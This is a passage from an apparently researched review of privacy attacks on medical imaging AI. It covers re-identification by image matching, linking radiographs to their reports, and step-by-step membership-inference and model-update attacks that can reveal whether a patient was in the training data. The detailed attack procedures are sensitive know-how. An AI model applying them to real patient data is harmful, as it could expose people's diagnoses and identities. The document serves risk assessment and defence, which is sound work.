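### What radiologists remember

Ethics committees sometimes worry about the simpler risk that a radiologist who reads an unnamed image for research will recognise a former patient. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, tested this under conditions that made remembering easier. Radiologists in a German hospital network read ten chest radiographs labelled with invented names, without knowing that a memory test would follow. At least a day later they saw twelve more, six of which were newer images of patients from the first session.

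The main analysis covered 33 readers and 396 readings. The readers did badly despite favourable conditions. They recognised 99 of 198 returning patients (50.0%), but also falsely remembered 40 of 198 new patients (20.2%). In only five readings did they recall a correct name or the patient's place in the first session's sequence. The images came from just 27 patients, and the analysis left out 43 other radiologists who finished both sessions because their data were too incomplete.

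The result weakens one argument for withholding a dataset, but it can't show that the dataset is anonymous. Under the GDPR, that depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, and memory is only one of them. A person who can't recognise a patient from a chest image can still run software that does. Fink and colleagues similarly caution that legal status also depends on what other data are available and who has access. They advise more caution where a reader could check a suspected identity in the local archive, as a hospital radiologist often can.

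### One scan against a million

In a large dataset, the radiologists' false alarms would far outnumber their correct recognitions. Fink and colleagues calculate that a radiologist who knew one patient among 1,000 would make, on average, 0.5 correct recognitions and 202 false ones. Software makes fewer mistakes, but it can search far more images.

Packhäuser and colleagues' verification network wrongly matched 889 of 50,000 pairs, a rate of 1.778%, and found 92.87% of true pairs. Suppose an attacker uses it to compare the January radiograph with a collection that contains one other image of the same woman and many images of strangers. If those rates hold, the expected results are:

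| Strangers' images | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.93 | 17,780 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 178 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 17.8 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 1.8 | 34% |

In the original test, 98% of the matches were correct because half of the pairs were two scans of the same patient. Every row of the table uses the same network and differs only in the number of other patients.

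Ranking the images by score, without a cut-off, can still place many strangers ahead of the patient. An AUC of 0.9940 means that a random stranger's image outscores a true match 0.6% of the time. In a collection of a million images, about 6,000 strangers' images would therefore rank above the patient's on average, although a few difficult cases may account for much of that average. A test on 50,000 pairs of images from different people could not show that a network was good enough for this search. Even if the network made no errors on those pairs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 60 false matches per million.

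The example shows that an AUC measured on pairs is a poor guide to how well a search will work, so anyone assessing the risk should look for a test with a realistic number of candidates. Large searches can still succeed. Heinrich's software usually ranked the right person above more than 5,700 others, which requires an error rate far below 1.778%. Attackers can also shorten the list of candidates. Someone who knows the woman's hospital, her approximate age and the month of her scan might start from the bottom row of the table, and could check two or three candidates by eye.

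### Matching an image to its report

A hospital may share radiographs for research but withhold the written reports, because a report contains much more than a diagnosis. Vision-language models can weaken that separation because developers train them to give an image and its report similar embeddings. An attacker with an unnamed radiograph and a set of reports can then find the report whose embedding is closest to the image's.

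*Cross-modal linkage risk in clinical vision-language models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) tested how often four models with increasing medical specialisation could match a scan to its report, using public datasets in which the correct pairs are known. With 100 candidate reports, a random guess is right 1% of the time. CLIP, a general model, picked the right report 1.2% of the time, and PubMedCLIP, adapted to medical images and text, 1.6%. The broader biomedical model BiomedCLIP reached 5.8%, and BioViL-T, which specialises in chest radiographs, 15.4%. This order suggests that the training that makes a model useful to radiologists also makes it better at linking patients' scans to their reports, though the models differed in other ways too.

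BioViL-T picked the correct report from 10,000 candidates 0.496% of the time. That is about 50 times the rate expected by chance, but the model was still wrong about 199 times in 200. When all the candidate reports described similar findings, the rate fell to 0.343%, so shared diagnoses explain only part of the matching. On a second hospital's data, the rate was 0.153%.

As a defence, the group used differential privacy to retrain only the last layers, which place images and text in their common space. The rate of correct first choices among 10,000 reports fell by 61.8%, from 0.496% to 0.190%, while the average AUC for detecting 14 findings fell only from 0.796 to 0.794. On the second hospital's data, the rate fell by about 40%. The trade-off is good, but 0.190% is still 19 times chance. The mathematical guarantee of differential privacy covers the records used in the retraining. The linkage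 test used other patients' records, so the improvement for them was measured but is not guaranteed. An alternative without differential privacy raised the rate to 0.924%.

### Does linkage need intent and a second dataset?

Rui Santos of the Spross Research Institute in Zurich and colleagues were less worried in a March 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. They wrote that linkage is unlikely "without deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*. They also objected to treating a prediction of someone's age, sex or ethnicity as identification. In The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026), they said the main risk is that someone combines such features with outside data.

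Demographics alone are unlikely to identify a patient. Bajar and colleagues could predict recorded sex from brain embeddings with up to 95.5% accuracy, but knowing a person's sex only halves the list of candidates. Knowing their age to within a ten-year band might divide the list by another eight, leaving about 60,000 people out of a million.

However, such details can be very effective when combined with image matching. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tested a newer medical model on a dataset with four recorded attributes, including the year of the scan. Among each method's 100 highest-confidence links, about 2% were correct using the model alone, 56% using the attributes alone, and 99% using both. These were the easiest 100 cases out of more than 25,000, the attributes were accurate, and the correct report was always among the candidates. In a similar test with fewer attributes, errors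 in a tenth of the attribute values cut the success rate from 68% to 30%.

The need for a second, named dataset protects patients well against a stranger who downloads a research collection, but much less against a service that already has named accounts and earlier scans. If the woman uploads the January radiograph to such a service under her own name, and the company later obtains unnamed radiographs from her hospital to train a model, including the June image, it has everything that Packhäuser and colleagues' attack requires. It also has details such as her age, her city and perhaps a conversation about her cough, which could reduce a million candidates to a few. The experiments did not include phone photographs of a screen, which might be harder to match than original files.

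Someone would still have to choose to make the comparison. A contract like I-MED's, which barred the developer from identifying patients, can forbid it, and there is no public evidence that any company has done it. But a company could have a well-meant reason to compare scans. Vargas Quiros and colleagues built their retinal system to catch photographs filed under the wrong patient, and it found mislabelled images in all three collections they examined. A service that added the same check for safety would be running matching software on its users' scans every day.

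Under the EU court's ruling on coded data, the same unnamed radiographs might be anonymous for a small developer with no other records but personal data for a company that has the patients' accounts.

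## Testing whether a patient was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a copy of the January radiograph uses the medical model's output to infer whether the developer trained on it. The attack reveals nothing new about the picture, but it can expose the patient's connection to the group whose data the developer collected, which can be more sensitive than the picture itself.

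Learning that a patient was in the training data reveals little if the developer trained on a broad population, but amounts to a diagnosis if every record came from patients with one disease, as Ben Glocker of Imperial College London explains in a news article by Ntumba. His example is a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A stranger can't tell from ordinary blood results that someone has cancer, but could infer it from their presence in the training data, because a developer would train such a model only on cancer patients. The Technical University of Munich's press release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) describes a hypothetical patient who gives data to cancer research, recovers, and years later pays a higher insurance premium because an attacker's finding has reached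 the insurer.

Membership of some groups is sensitive even if the records contain no diagnosis. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives mental health studies and addiction treatment programmes as examples.

### Comparing models trained with and without the record

In the simplest attack, the attacker submits a patient's record and assumes that a very confident answer means the model trained on it. This often fails because some records are easy for any model. For example, a clearly normal chest image gets a confident "no pneumonia" whether or not it was in the training data. According to *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026), a credible test has to separate the effect of training on a record from the record's difficulty.

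The likelihood-ratio attack does this by estimating how models score one particular record with and without training on it:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the developer's and trains many comparison models on different random halves of it. About half of these models train on the record in question.
2. The attacker runs the record through every comparison model and notes each one's confidence in the correct answer.
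3. The attacker converts each confidence p into ln(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch together near 0 and 1, and this formula spreads them into something close to a bell curve.
4. The attacker calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the models that trained on the record, and does the same for the models that did not.
5. The attacker runs the record through the real model and calculates how likely its score is under each of the two curves. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the developer trained on the record.

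In the earlier example, the January radiograph scored 0.04 for pneumonia on a model that trained on it and would have scored 0.11 without that training. The confidence in the correct answer, no pneumonia, is therefore 0.96 with training and 0.89 without. Step 3 converts these to 3.18 and 2.09.

A record is most exposed when the two curves barely overlap. The following formula measures this:

θ = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

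μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from models that trained on the record, and μ_out and σ_out are the same for models that did not. Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, converts the result into a probability. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, θ is the attack's AUC for this record.

Suppose the means are 2.0 and 1.0 and both standard deviations are 0.5. The difference of 1.0 divided by √(0.25 + 0.25) is about 1.41, so θ is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. If the means were equal, θ would be 0.5.

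Even a θ of 0.92 can leave the attacker unsure about a particular model. With the same invented numbers, the real model is 3.3 times as likely to give a score of 1.8 if the developer trained on the record as it is if the developer didn't. An attacker who initially saw a 10% chance that the record was in the training data would raise that estimate to only 27%.

### A low average can hide exposed patients

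Researchers used to report mainly the average success rate of these attacks across a whole dataset. Knolle, Menten and colleagues instead calculated the risk for each patient in *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026). They attacked laboratory models trained on seven sets of real clinical data. One set contained 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest radiographs, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Attacks could succeed almost every time on some patients even where the average success rate was close to that of guessing.

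These findings are compatible because a few exposed patients barely change an average. If θ is 0.99 for ten patients in a group of 10,000 and 0.5 for everyone else, the average is 0.5005, which looks safe. Moritz Knolle told Physics World that privacy that only works on average "has little meaning."

Larger models exposed more patients. DHInsights' *In AI training data, underrepresented populations face greater privacy risks* (2026) reports that the share of patients for whom attacks succeeded almost perfectly rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 in the largest models. It gives the lower figure for the "smallest datasets", probably an error for the smallest models.

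The risk was also higher for groups with few patients in the training data, whether Knolle and colleagues grouped patients by disease, race, insurance, sex or how the image was taken. In one emergency department dataset, according to DHInsights, records from Black patients were 31% more common among the highest-risk records than in the dataset as a whole. Records from cancer patients were 18% more common, and records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were 126% more common. If the highest-risk records are the top 1%, they include only about 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records, though that is still an unfair burden on the group.

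A likely reason is that a model has fewer similar examples to learn from when a record is unusual, so its answer depends more on that record. A hospital could therefore improve the model's accuracy for a small group, and make each member harder to detect, by recruiting more patients from that group, though the patients who join first would face more of the risk.

A model's type matters as well as its size. A follow-up study, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), tested three types on emergency department records. It measured how often including a patient's data in the training set caused a statistically significant change in the model's predictions on that patient's record, which is the signal that membership inference uses. This happened for 93.53% of training records with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, compared with 3.61% with a neural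 network and 0.77% with logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs. A statistically significant change can still be too small for a reliable attack. But random forests are common in clinical prediction from tables of data, and a developer who worried only about large neural networks would overlook them.

### The same radiographs, with different training

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) audited chest radiograph models and showed how much depends on choices during training. They froze the parameters of three encoders, large ready-made networks that turn an image into an embedding, and trained only the head, the small final part that turns the embedding into diagnoses. Many developers adapt a foundation model to their own patients this way.

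For each configuration, they trained 200 heads, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 heads. They compared linear heads, which compute a single weighted sum for each diagnosis, with multilayer heads, which add a layer of 512 units between the embedding and the diagnoses and have many more parameters. The heads in the table below trained on the CheXpert dataset for 30 epochs, or passes through the data.

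| Encoder | Head | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | Patients at or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | Multilayer | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| DINOv2 | Linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 | Multilayer | 0.715 | 0.827 | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO | Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO | Multilayer | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

RAD-DINO, an encoder built for radiology, gave the most accurate diagnoses and also leaked the most. The share of patients with a θ of at least 0.9 was 1.4% with its linear head and 59.6% with its multilayer head. The diagnoses were no better with the multilayer head, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to notice the extra leakage.

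Training length mattered about as much as the kind of head. When Askari and Golnari trained the RAD-DINO multilayer head for five epochs instead of 30, the attack AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.694, the same as for the linear head, and the diagnostic AUC stayed at 0.770. Shrinking the head to eight units was less useful, because it lowered the attack AUC to 0.552 but also lowered the diagnostic AUC to 0.665.

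The pattern was similar on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection, where the attack AUC with RAD-DINO was 0.692 for the linear head and 0.810 for the multilayer one. On the same collection, protecting patients with a linear head or shorter training lowered BiomedCLIP's diagnostic AUC by about 0.02. The CheXpert results for RAD-DINO may be unusually high because its developers had included CheXpert images in the encoder's training data.

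Askari and Golnari trained each medical model once, in a laboratory, but their finding on training length is still a warning for continual learning. If a company trains for five epochs each month and keeps the January radiograph in its replay buffer, it will have trained on that image for 30 epochs after six updates. The leakage may not build up in the same way, since other images change between updates, but a developer can't assume that short monthly runs are safe without testing the later versions.

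### Unusual images and multiple images

In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, how clearly a patient's demographics showed in the embedding had practically no relationship with how exposed that patient was to a membership test. The embeddings did contain demographic information, since a simple classifier could predict sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings almost perfectly. The result counts against the idea that a model leaks membership because its embeddings reveal who the patient is, which would be a reason to remove information about sex, race and age.

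Askari and Golnari then used LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear calculation could use to predict these attributes. The attack AUC for the multilayer RAD-DINO head rose from 0.907 to 0.913, so erasure gave no protection, but it did make the diagnoses fairer. With BiomedCLIP, the model had called ill patients under 40 healthy more often than ill patients in the largest age group, and erasure reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points.

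Erasure probably failed because thousands of patients share the same sex, race and age group. An image is easier to detect when few others resemble it. The more exposed patients tended to have several findings, rare findings or embeddings far from anyone else's, but these features left most of the differences in exposure unexplained. The erasure was also incomplete, because a more complex classifier could still predict sex from the altered RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUC of 0.994.

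This is consistent with the unequal risks in the *Nature* article. A small group can be more exposed because its members' records are rare in the training data, even if the model does not use their demographics to single them out. Deleting the race field or erasing race from the embeddings does not make those records less rare.

Patients with more images also appeared to be at greater risk, but much of this came from Askari and Golnari giving each patient the highest θ among their images. If every image independently had a 2% chance of scoring at least 0.9, a patient with one image would have a 2% chance of reaching that level and a patient with ten would have an 18% chance, even though each image was equally exposed. On CheXpert, the number of images explained 19% to 33% of the variation between patients when the researchers used the maximum. When they used the average or one randomly chosen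 image, it explained 4% or less in every configuration except the linear head on RAD-DINO.

The best score depends on which images the attacker has. The maximum score across a patient's images is the right measure of the risk from a hospital employee, who can test everything in the patient's folder and concentrate on the most exposed image. It overstates the risk from someone who found only one radiograph on a shared phone.

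### What the attacker needs

Georg Kaissis, one of the *Nature* article's senior authors, says in TUM's release that an attacker needs a copy of the record, access to the model, and computers and similar data to train the comparison models. The copy is often the hardest of these for an outsider to get, though the earlier leaks show how one might get it. Hospital staff may already have both the record and the model.

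The strongest version of the attack uses 32 to 256 comparison models, and few people have the computing power to train a large medical model that many times. But heads on a public encoder are small, and Askari and Golnari trained all 200 of theirs in parallel on the same batches. An attacker who knew which encoder a company used could train comparison heads in a similar way.

The attack also requires less skill than it used to. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave AI agents a clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions for a security audit. One of the audit's four parts was a simple membership test with four comparison models. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. Newer models are much more capable. However, the agents received both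 the data and the instructions, and an attacker would still have to find suitable data.

### The argument that these attacks matter little

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) imagines that Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a training set. She knows some facts about him, and her attack indicates that the developer trained on a record with those facts. But somebody else may share them, so Neil can plausibly deny that the record is his. Alice could be certain only if the training set covered the entire population, and then she would not need an attack to know that Neil was in it. Even then, she could not learn his income if several matching records showed different incomes. Domingo-Ferrer accepts one important exception, which is that membership reveals a person's disease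 if everyone in the training set has it.

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 influential attacks and found that none was at once reliable, light on computation and successful against an accurate model that was not overfitted. An overfitted model does much better on its training data than on new data, which makes it easy to tell whether a record was used in training. Of the 37 experiments that reported enough detail, 27 attacked models whose accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on training data than on new data. Most of the data was non-medical, including everyday photographs, handwritten digits and shopping records.

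Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested the likelihood-ratio attack on more carefully trained models. On a standard set of small photographs, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of images outside the training data, the attack detected 10.3% of the images used to train an ordinary model. Standard measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7%. When training also started from a pretrained network, the rate fell to 0.5% and the model became more accurate.

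They also did not let the attacker use the real model's training data to choose the threshold, since an outsider would not have that data. At a stricter threshold, and when one in ten candidates was a true member, an average of 91% of the positive results were correct for models with measures against overfitting, and 71% for models that also started from a ready-made network. When they repeated the training, the attack flagged a considerably different set of records. All three papers come from the same Spanish university and share authors, so they are not independent of one another.

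The results on individual patients rebut part of this argument. Alice knows only facts that other people might share with Neil, but someone with the January radiograph has an image that no other patient has. The woman therefore can't say that the matching record belongs to someone else, but she can still say that the test was wrong. How convincing that is depends on what proportion of the people the attacker might test were in the training data.

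In Askari and Golnari's most exposed configuration, the attack detected 12.4% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. If half of the candidates are members, 99% of positive results are correct, compared with 93% if one in ten is a member and 56% if one in 100 is. For the linear head on the same encoder, the three figures are 97%, 76% and 23%. If an attacker found the radiograph with no clue to the hospital, the chance of membership before the test would be near the low end of this range. A colleague who knows the patient had a scan there in January starts with a much stronger suspicion, but would learn less from the result.

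For the most exposed patients, the evidence can be strong even if the attacker initially thinks it unlikely that the record was used. If the means in the earlier example were 3.5 and 1.0 instead of 2.0 and 1.0, θ would be 0.9998, and a score of 3.5 would be about 270,000 times as likely with the record in the training data as without it. Even if only one of 1,000 candidates had been in the training data, the attacker would be more than 99% sure that this record was the one. Such extreme ratios assume that the bell curves hold far from their centres, and 100 comparison models on each side are too few to confirm that. But the attacker can use those models to look for exposed records before testing the real one. Jebreel and Sánchez's own results are consistent with this to some extent, because the ranking of records by exposure was more stable than the list of flagged records.

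The critics are probably right about a typical patient in a large, well-trained model of general chest disease, but they are less convincing about a patient with a rare condition, a model for one disease, or a small update set from a single hospital. Both sides agree that developers should always avoid overfitting. They disagree mainly about differential privacy, which Domingo-Ferrer considers often unnecessary and Knolle and colleagues recommend.

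### Restricting access and hiding confidence scores

Knolle and colleagues also call for strict control over who can use medical models, according to Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026). This would stop strangers from testing leaked records on a public website, but it would do less against hospital staff, who need the model for their work. Limiting the number of queries would not help much either, because most of the attack runs on the comparison models. The attacker may need the real model to process the record only once, which looks the same as ordinary clinical use.

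A company could instead show only the diagnosis and hide the confidence score. The best medical evidence on this comes from LORIS, the only system in these experiments that is in use. It is a public tool on a US government website that predicts how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, entered cases into the website and reconstructed the model's parameters from the results, even though the website rounded its scores. They then tested which of six published patient groups its developers had used for training. Their attack gave the right group a score of 0.994 out of 1, but it also gave 0.814 to a group from the same original dataset that the developers had used only for testing.

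The attack identified a group of patients rather than an individual, and the developers had already published which group it was. It still shows that rounding the scores is weak protection for a simple model.

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also trained their own models in the same way as LORIS to see how much each level of access reveals. They attacked each model to identify which of the six groups had been in its training data. In a harder test, they tried to detect whether a group of 35 patients had been added to a training set of 964. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

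| What the attacker sees | Correct on all six groups | Correct on the group of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no predictions | 91% | 51% |
| Scores | 99% | 92% |
| Parameters | More than 99.9% | 100% |

Hiding the scores concealed the small group almost completely but did little to conceal the larger ones. It would also leave radiologists unable to tell a borderline result from a near-certain one.

A more determined attacker can recover some of the hidden information by submitting altered copies of the record. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a test of this approach on a non-medical model protected by HAMP, a defence that disguises the model's confidence. The attacker submits 18 versions of an image, some mirrored and some shifted by four pixels, and records how often the model predicts the correct label. The attack detected 28.5% of members while wrongly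 flagging 0.1% of non-members. The researchers had deliberately given the test images wrong labels, which makes membership much easier to detect. The detection rate for ordinary scans would therefore probably be lower. Unlike a single query, 18 nearly identical radiographs in a row would also stand out in a hospital's logs.

According to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026), a company that offers someone else's model through its own interface shares responsibility under the GDPR if the interface exposes signals that make membership inference possible. The company can control the interface only while the model stays on its own servers. If a hospital runs its own copy, anyone there who can open the model's files can calculate the scores that the interface hides.

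## What comparing two versions of a model reveals

A locked model gives the January radiograph the same score every time someone submits it. If the company retrains the model, the score may change, and the change depends partly on which patients were in the update set. Someone who has the scores from before and after an update can often learn more than they could from either set alone. Researchers have shown this with non-medical models in laboratories. There is no known test on a medical imaging model, including from 2025 and 2026.

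A simple average shows why the comparison works. Suppose a hospital reports that the average age of 1,000 patients is 50.00, then adds one patient and reports 50.03. Neither average alone reveals anyone's age, but 1,001 × 50.03 − 1,000 × 50.00 is about 80, the new patient's age. A medical model's parameters are not averages of its training images, so subtracting one version from another cannot isolate a new patient's data this cleanly. The experiments measure how much information the comparison still reveals.

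### Working out what was in an update

The first systematic study was by Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*. Their attacker can query both versions but does not need a copy of any record in the update set:

1. The attacker chooses 100 images of their own, called the probing set, submits them to the old version and saves the scores.
2. After the update, the attacker submits the same 100 images to the new version.
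3. The attacker subtracts one set of scores from the other. If the model chooses between ten labels, this gives 1,000 differences.
4. The attacker trains a similar model on similar data, makes 10,000 separate updates to it with known records, and notes the differences that each update causes.
5. The attacker trains a second network on these examples to work backwards from the differences to the update set, and then applies it to the real differences.

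The group tested this on handwritten digits, small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and Instagram check-ins at places in New York. When the model was updated with a single record, the attack identified the record's label correctly for 68% of digits (guessing would have been right about 10% of the time), 96% of photographs (10%) and 97% of check-ins (29%). In a medical model, the label would be the diagnosis. The attack also produced a rough copy of the new photograph, with less than half the error of a random photograph with the same label.

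Updates of 100 records leaked much less about each record. For photographs, the attack correctly identified the most common label in the update set 29% of the time, about three times as often as guessing would. To reconstruct the records, it generated 20,000 images, sorted them into 100 clusters and kept one image from each. The intermediate images for an aeroplane, for example, were blurry shapes on the correct blue background. Adding random noise to the model's scores made the single-label attack less accurate but did not weaken the 100-record reconstruction.

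The study's conditions favoured the attacker, because the photographs were only 32 pixels wide and the developer trained each update on new records alone. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether someone could recover a radiograph from a monthly update with thousands of patients. But some medical updates are small. In the breathing-tube study, each hospital supplied only about 50 training images.

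### Testing one patient's image in both versions

An attacker who already has a patient's image can check whether its score rose more than the scores of unrelated images after an update. Suppose the attacker converts confidences into scores with the same formula as in the single-model attack. One patient's image scores 1.0 before the update and 1.9 after it, so the model's confidence in the correct answer has risen from 73% to 87%. The scores of unrelated images also drift, because the update changes parameters that affect every image. The attacker measures an average drift of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

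With only the new version, the attacker would have to compare the 1.9 with the scores of images that were not in the training data. Suppose these average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The two calculations, with these invented numbers, are:

Both versions: (1.9 − 1.0 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 2.7 standard deviations

New version alone: (1.9 − 1.2) / 1.0 = 0.7 standard deviations

If the scores and the drift follow bell curves, about 24% of unrelated images would score 1.9 or more on the new version, but the scores of only about 0.4% would rise by 0.9 or more between versions.

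The old version acts as a control for each image. The new version's scores vary mostly because some images are easier than others. The old version's score already reflects how easy an image is, so subtracting it removes most of that variation. In the single-model attack, the attacker has to train many comparison models to get a similar control, whereas here the developer has already supplied one.

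The control depends on how closely the old and new versions' scores for unrelated images correlate. For the deviation to fall from 1.0 to 0.3, the correlation must be about 0.95. Retraining from a new random starting point would probably weaken it. A rise in an image's score also doesn't prove that the image was in the update set. If the attacker tests 1,000 radiographs and only one was in the set, about four others will rise as much by chance. The score could also have risen because the developer trained on a similar image, such as another radiograph of the same patient.

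In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) analysed attacks on averages mathematically. An attack that uses only the latest average gets weaker as data accumulate, because each record becomes a smaller share of the total. But an attack that compares the averages just before and just after a record was added stays equally strong however many updates follow.

Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, measured the advantage with trained models. They tried subtracting the old score from the new score and dividing the new score by the old, and neither was always better. In one test, they trained a model on 1,000 small pictures of clothing and then updated it with ten more. Half the candidates were in the update set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best attack on the new version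 alone was right 52% of the time, and the best attack using both versions was right 79% of the time. The comparison also helped on the other three datasets, of photographs, shopping records and film reviews. The attacker had unusual help in these tests, because the researchers set the threshold using a collection that contained the real update records.

### Finding out when a record was used

An attacker with a series of versions can also estimate when a record entered the training data. In a test with eight updates to a photograph model, Jagielski and colleagues identified the right update 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. They point out that the date could show when a patient became ill. For the woman with the January radiograph, it would show the month of her scan.

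Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, extended this to series of 60 to 80 versions in which records could enter, leave and re-enter the training data. They trained a network to detect entries and exits from changes in a record's score over time. It identified the exact version of entry 81% of the time for a small language model and 71% of the time for an image model. They give the example of a person who asks an online service many health questions during an illness and stops after recovering. If the service trains on recent questions, the dates of entry and exit show roughly when the person was ill.

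The conditions favoured the attack here too. The language model overfitted severely, with 99% accuracy on its training data but only 43% on new data. In some experiments, the group removed records by training the model on them with deliberately wrong labels, which probably makes the removal easier to detect than omitting them from the next training run.

The two studies also differ on how well hiding confidence scores seems to work. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under plausible assumptions, an attacker who sees only whether each answer is right gains no accuracy from having the old version as well as the new one. But when Fu and colleagues hid the small language model's scores, their attack's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 91% to 88%. Their attacker could follow right and wrong answers across 80 versions instead of two. Hiding scores is therefore likely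 to protect patients better if the model rarely changes.

### When a record changes

Patients' records also change after a developer has trained a model on them. A radiologist may correct a label, or a patient may receive a new diagnosis. In *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023) tested whether an attacker could work out the new value of one field in a record. The field was marital status in census data, which had five possible values, and the borrower's state in loan data, which had 51.

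The attacker knows the rest of the record, including the label the model should predict. In the one-model attack, the attacker tries every possible value on the new version of the model and picks the one that gives the highest confidence in that label. In the two-model attack, the attacker tries every possible value on both versions and picks the one for which confidence rose most from the old version to the new. The table shows how often each attack found the new value after one record changed.

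| Change | New version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 12% | 32% |
| Married to separated | 51% | 43% |
| Unmarried to married | 6% | 38% |
| California to New York | 0% | 6% |
| California to South Dakota | 0% | 65% |

The one-model attack did better for "separated" mainly because it gave that answer so often. Across the census training set, it labelled 77% of people as separated or widowed, although only 4% were. Comparing the model with its old version corrected much of this bias. Rare values were the easiest to detect, as the difference between South Dakota and New York shows, though a remaining tendency to guess rare values may explain part of that difference. If the same holds in medicine, a change to an unusual diagnosis would be easier to detect than a change to a common one.

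The attacks were worse at finding which records had changed. When 100 of 1,000 married people had become divorced, 20 of the attacker's 100 best guesses were correct, compared with ten expected by chance. When about 2,700 of 27,000 records changed, the two-model attack found 35% of them but wrongly flagged 26% of the others, so only about 13% of the records it flagged had changed. This is no better than the one-model attack. Hui and colleagues used the same random starting point for both versions of the census model, and the attacks were less successful when the starting points differed.

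### What changes the risk

**The size and content of the update set.** A patient is usually harder to detect when the update includes many others. In the clothing test, detection accuracy fell from 79% with ten new images to 70% with 320. With small updates, training on old and new data together generally exposed the new records less than training on the new data alone. On the photographs, combined training exposed them more when updates were large, and on the shopping records it did so even for the smallest single update.

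Fu and colleagues measured how well someone could trace a record across 80 versions of a model and found that larger updates made their attack stronger. They suggest that large updates leave more lasting marks. A developer therefore can't assume that a bigger monthly batch is safe, especially if old versions remain available.

Unfamiliar data can also raise the risk. Jagielski and colleagues updated a model trained on photographs with new kinds of animal and vehicle. When the new kinds looked very different from the old ones and the update used only new data, the attack was right up to 69% of the time, compared with 56% when they looked similar. In medicine, unfamiliar cases are a common reason to retrain. When the Mayo Clinic group taught its model to recognise new heart recorders, for example, the patients who supplied the first images of these devices may have been more exposed than patients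 with familiar implants.

Waiting longer between releases usually means more patients per update and more drift. Suppose the company in the worked example retrained once a year, and unrelated images drifted by an average of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The same rise of 0.9 would then be only 0.75 standard deviations above the average, about as weak as the evidence from the new version alone. A yearly release also reveals only the year of a scan, not the month. But patients would have to wait longer for the company to correct the model's errors.

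**Access to old versions.** The F1 score of Fu and colleagues' attack fell from 90% to 73% when the attacker had only half of the versions, and to 48% with a quarter of them. Some companies deliberately keep old versions available, as OpenAI has done by offering customers dated versions of its models. Withdrawing old versions does not protect against an attacker who has already saved their outputs. An attacker using a probing set can save its scores in advance, but one testing a single patient must have submitted that patient's image to the old version before it was withdrawn.

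A hospital may already have the control that the attacker needs. The software would normally analyse the January radiograph on the day of the scan, before the company could train on it, so the control is in the hospital's archive if the hospital saves the confidence score. The Ohio State design includes version tags and an option to reprocess earlier scans. These features help doctors understand why a result has changed, but they would also let an employee compare versions without sending any unusual queries.

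A replay buffer stores old images so that the model can keep training on them. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, show how much this extra training can matter. They trained a network on 100 kinds of photograph in ten stages and tracked its accuracy on the images that such networks tend to memorise. With a buffer of 500 images, that accuracy dropped sharply after two more stages. It stayed high when the network could train on all the old images again. With a method that used no buffer, it also dropped sharply, but not straight to zero.

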